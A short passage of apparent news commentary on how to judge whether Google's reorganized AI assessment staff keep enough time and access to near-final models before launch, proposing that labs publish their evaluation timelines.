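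Access to models may be the best test, because it is central to the Google staff's complaint. For each major launch, a lab could publish the dates when its assessment staff first got a nearly final version, when they made their recommendation and when the lab made its decision. SecureBio has already published similar dates for its outside testing of GPT-6.2 Astra. If Google's team had six weeks with a model before the move and has six days afterwards, closer contact with other responsibility teams would do little to make up for the lost time. If the time stays the same and the researchers can still see what is changing during training, the staff's worst fears about access were probably mistaken.
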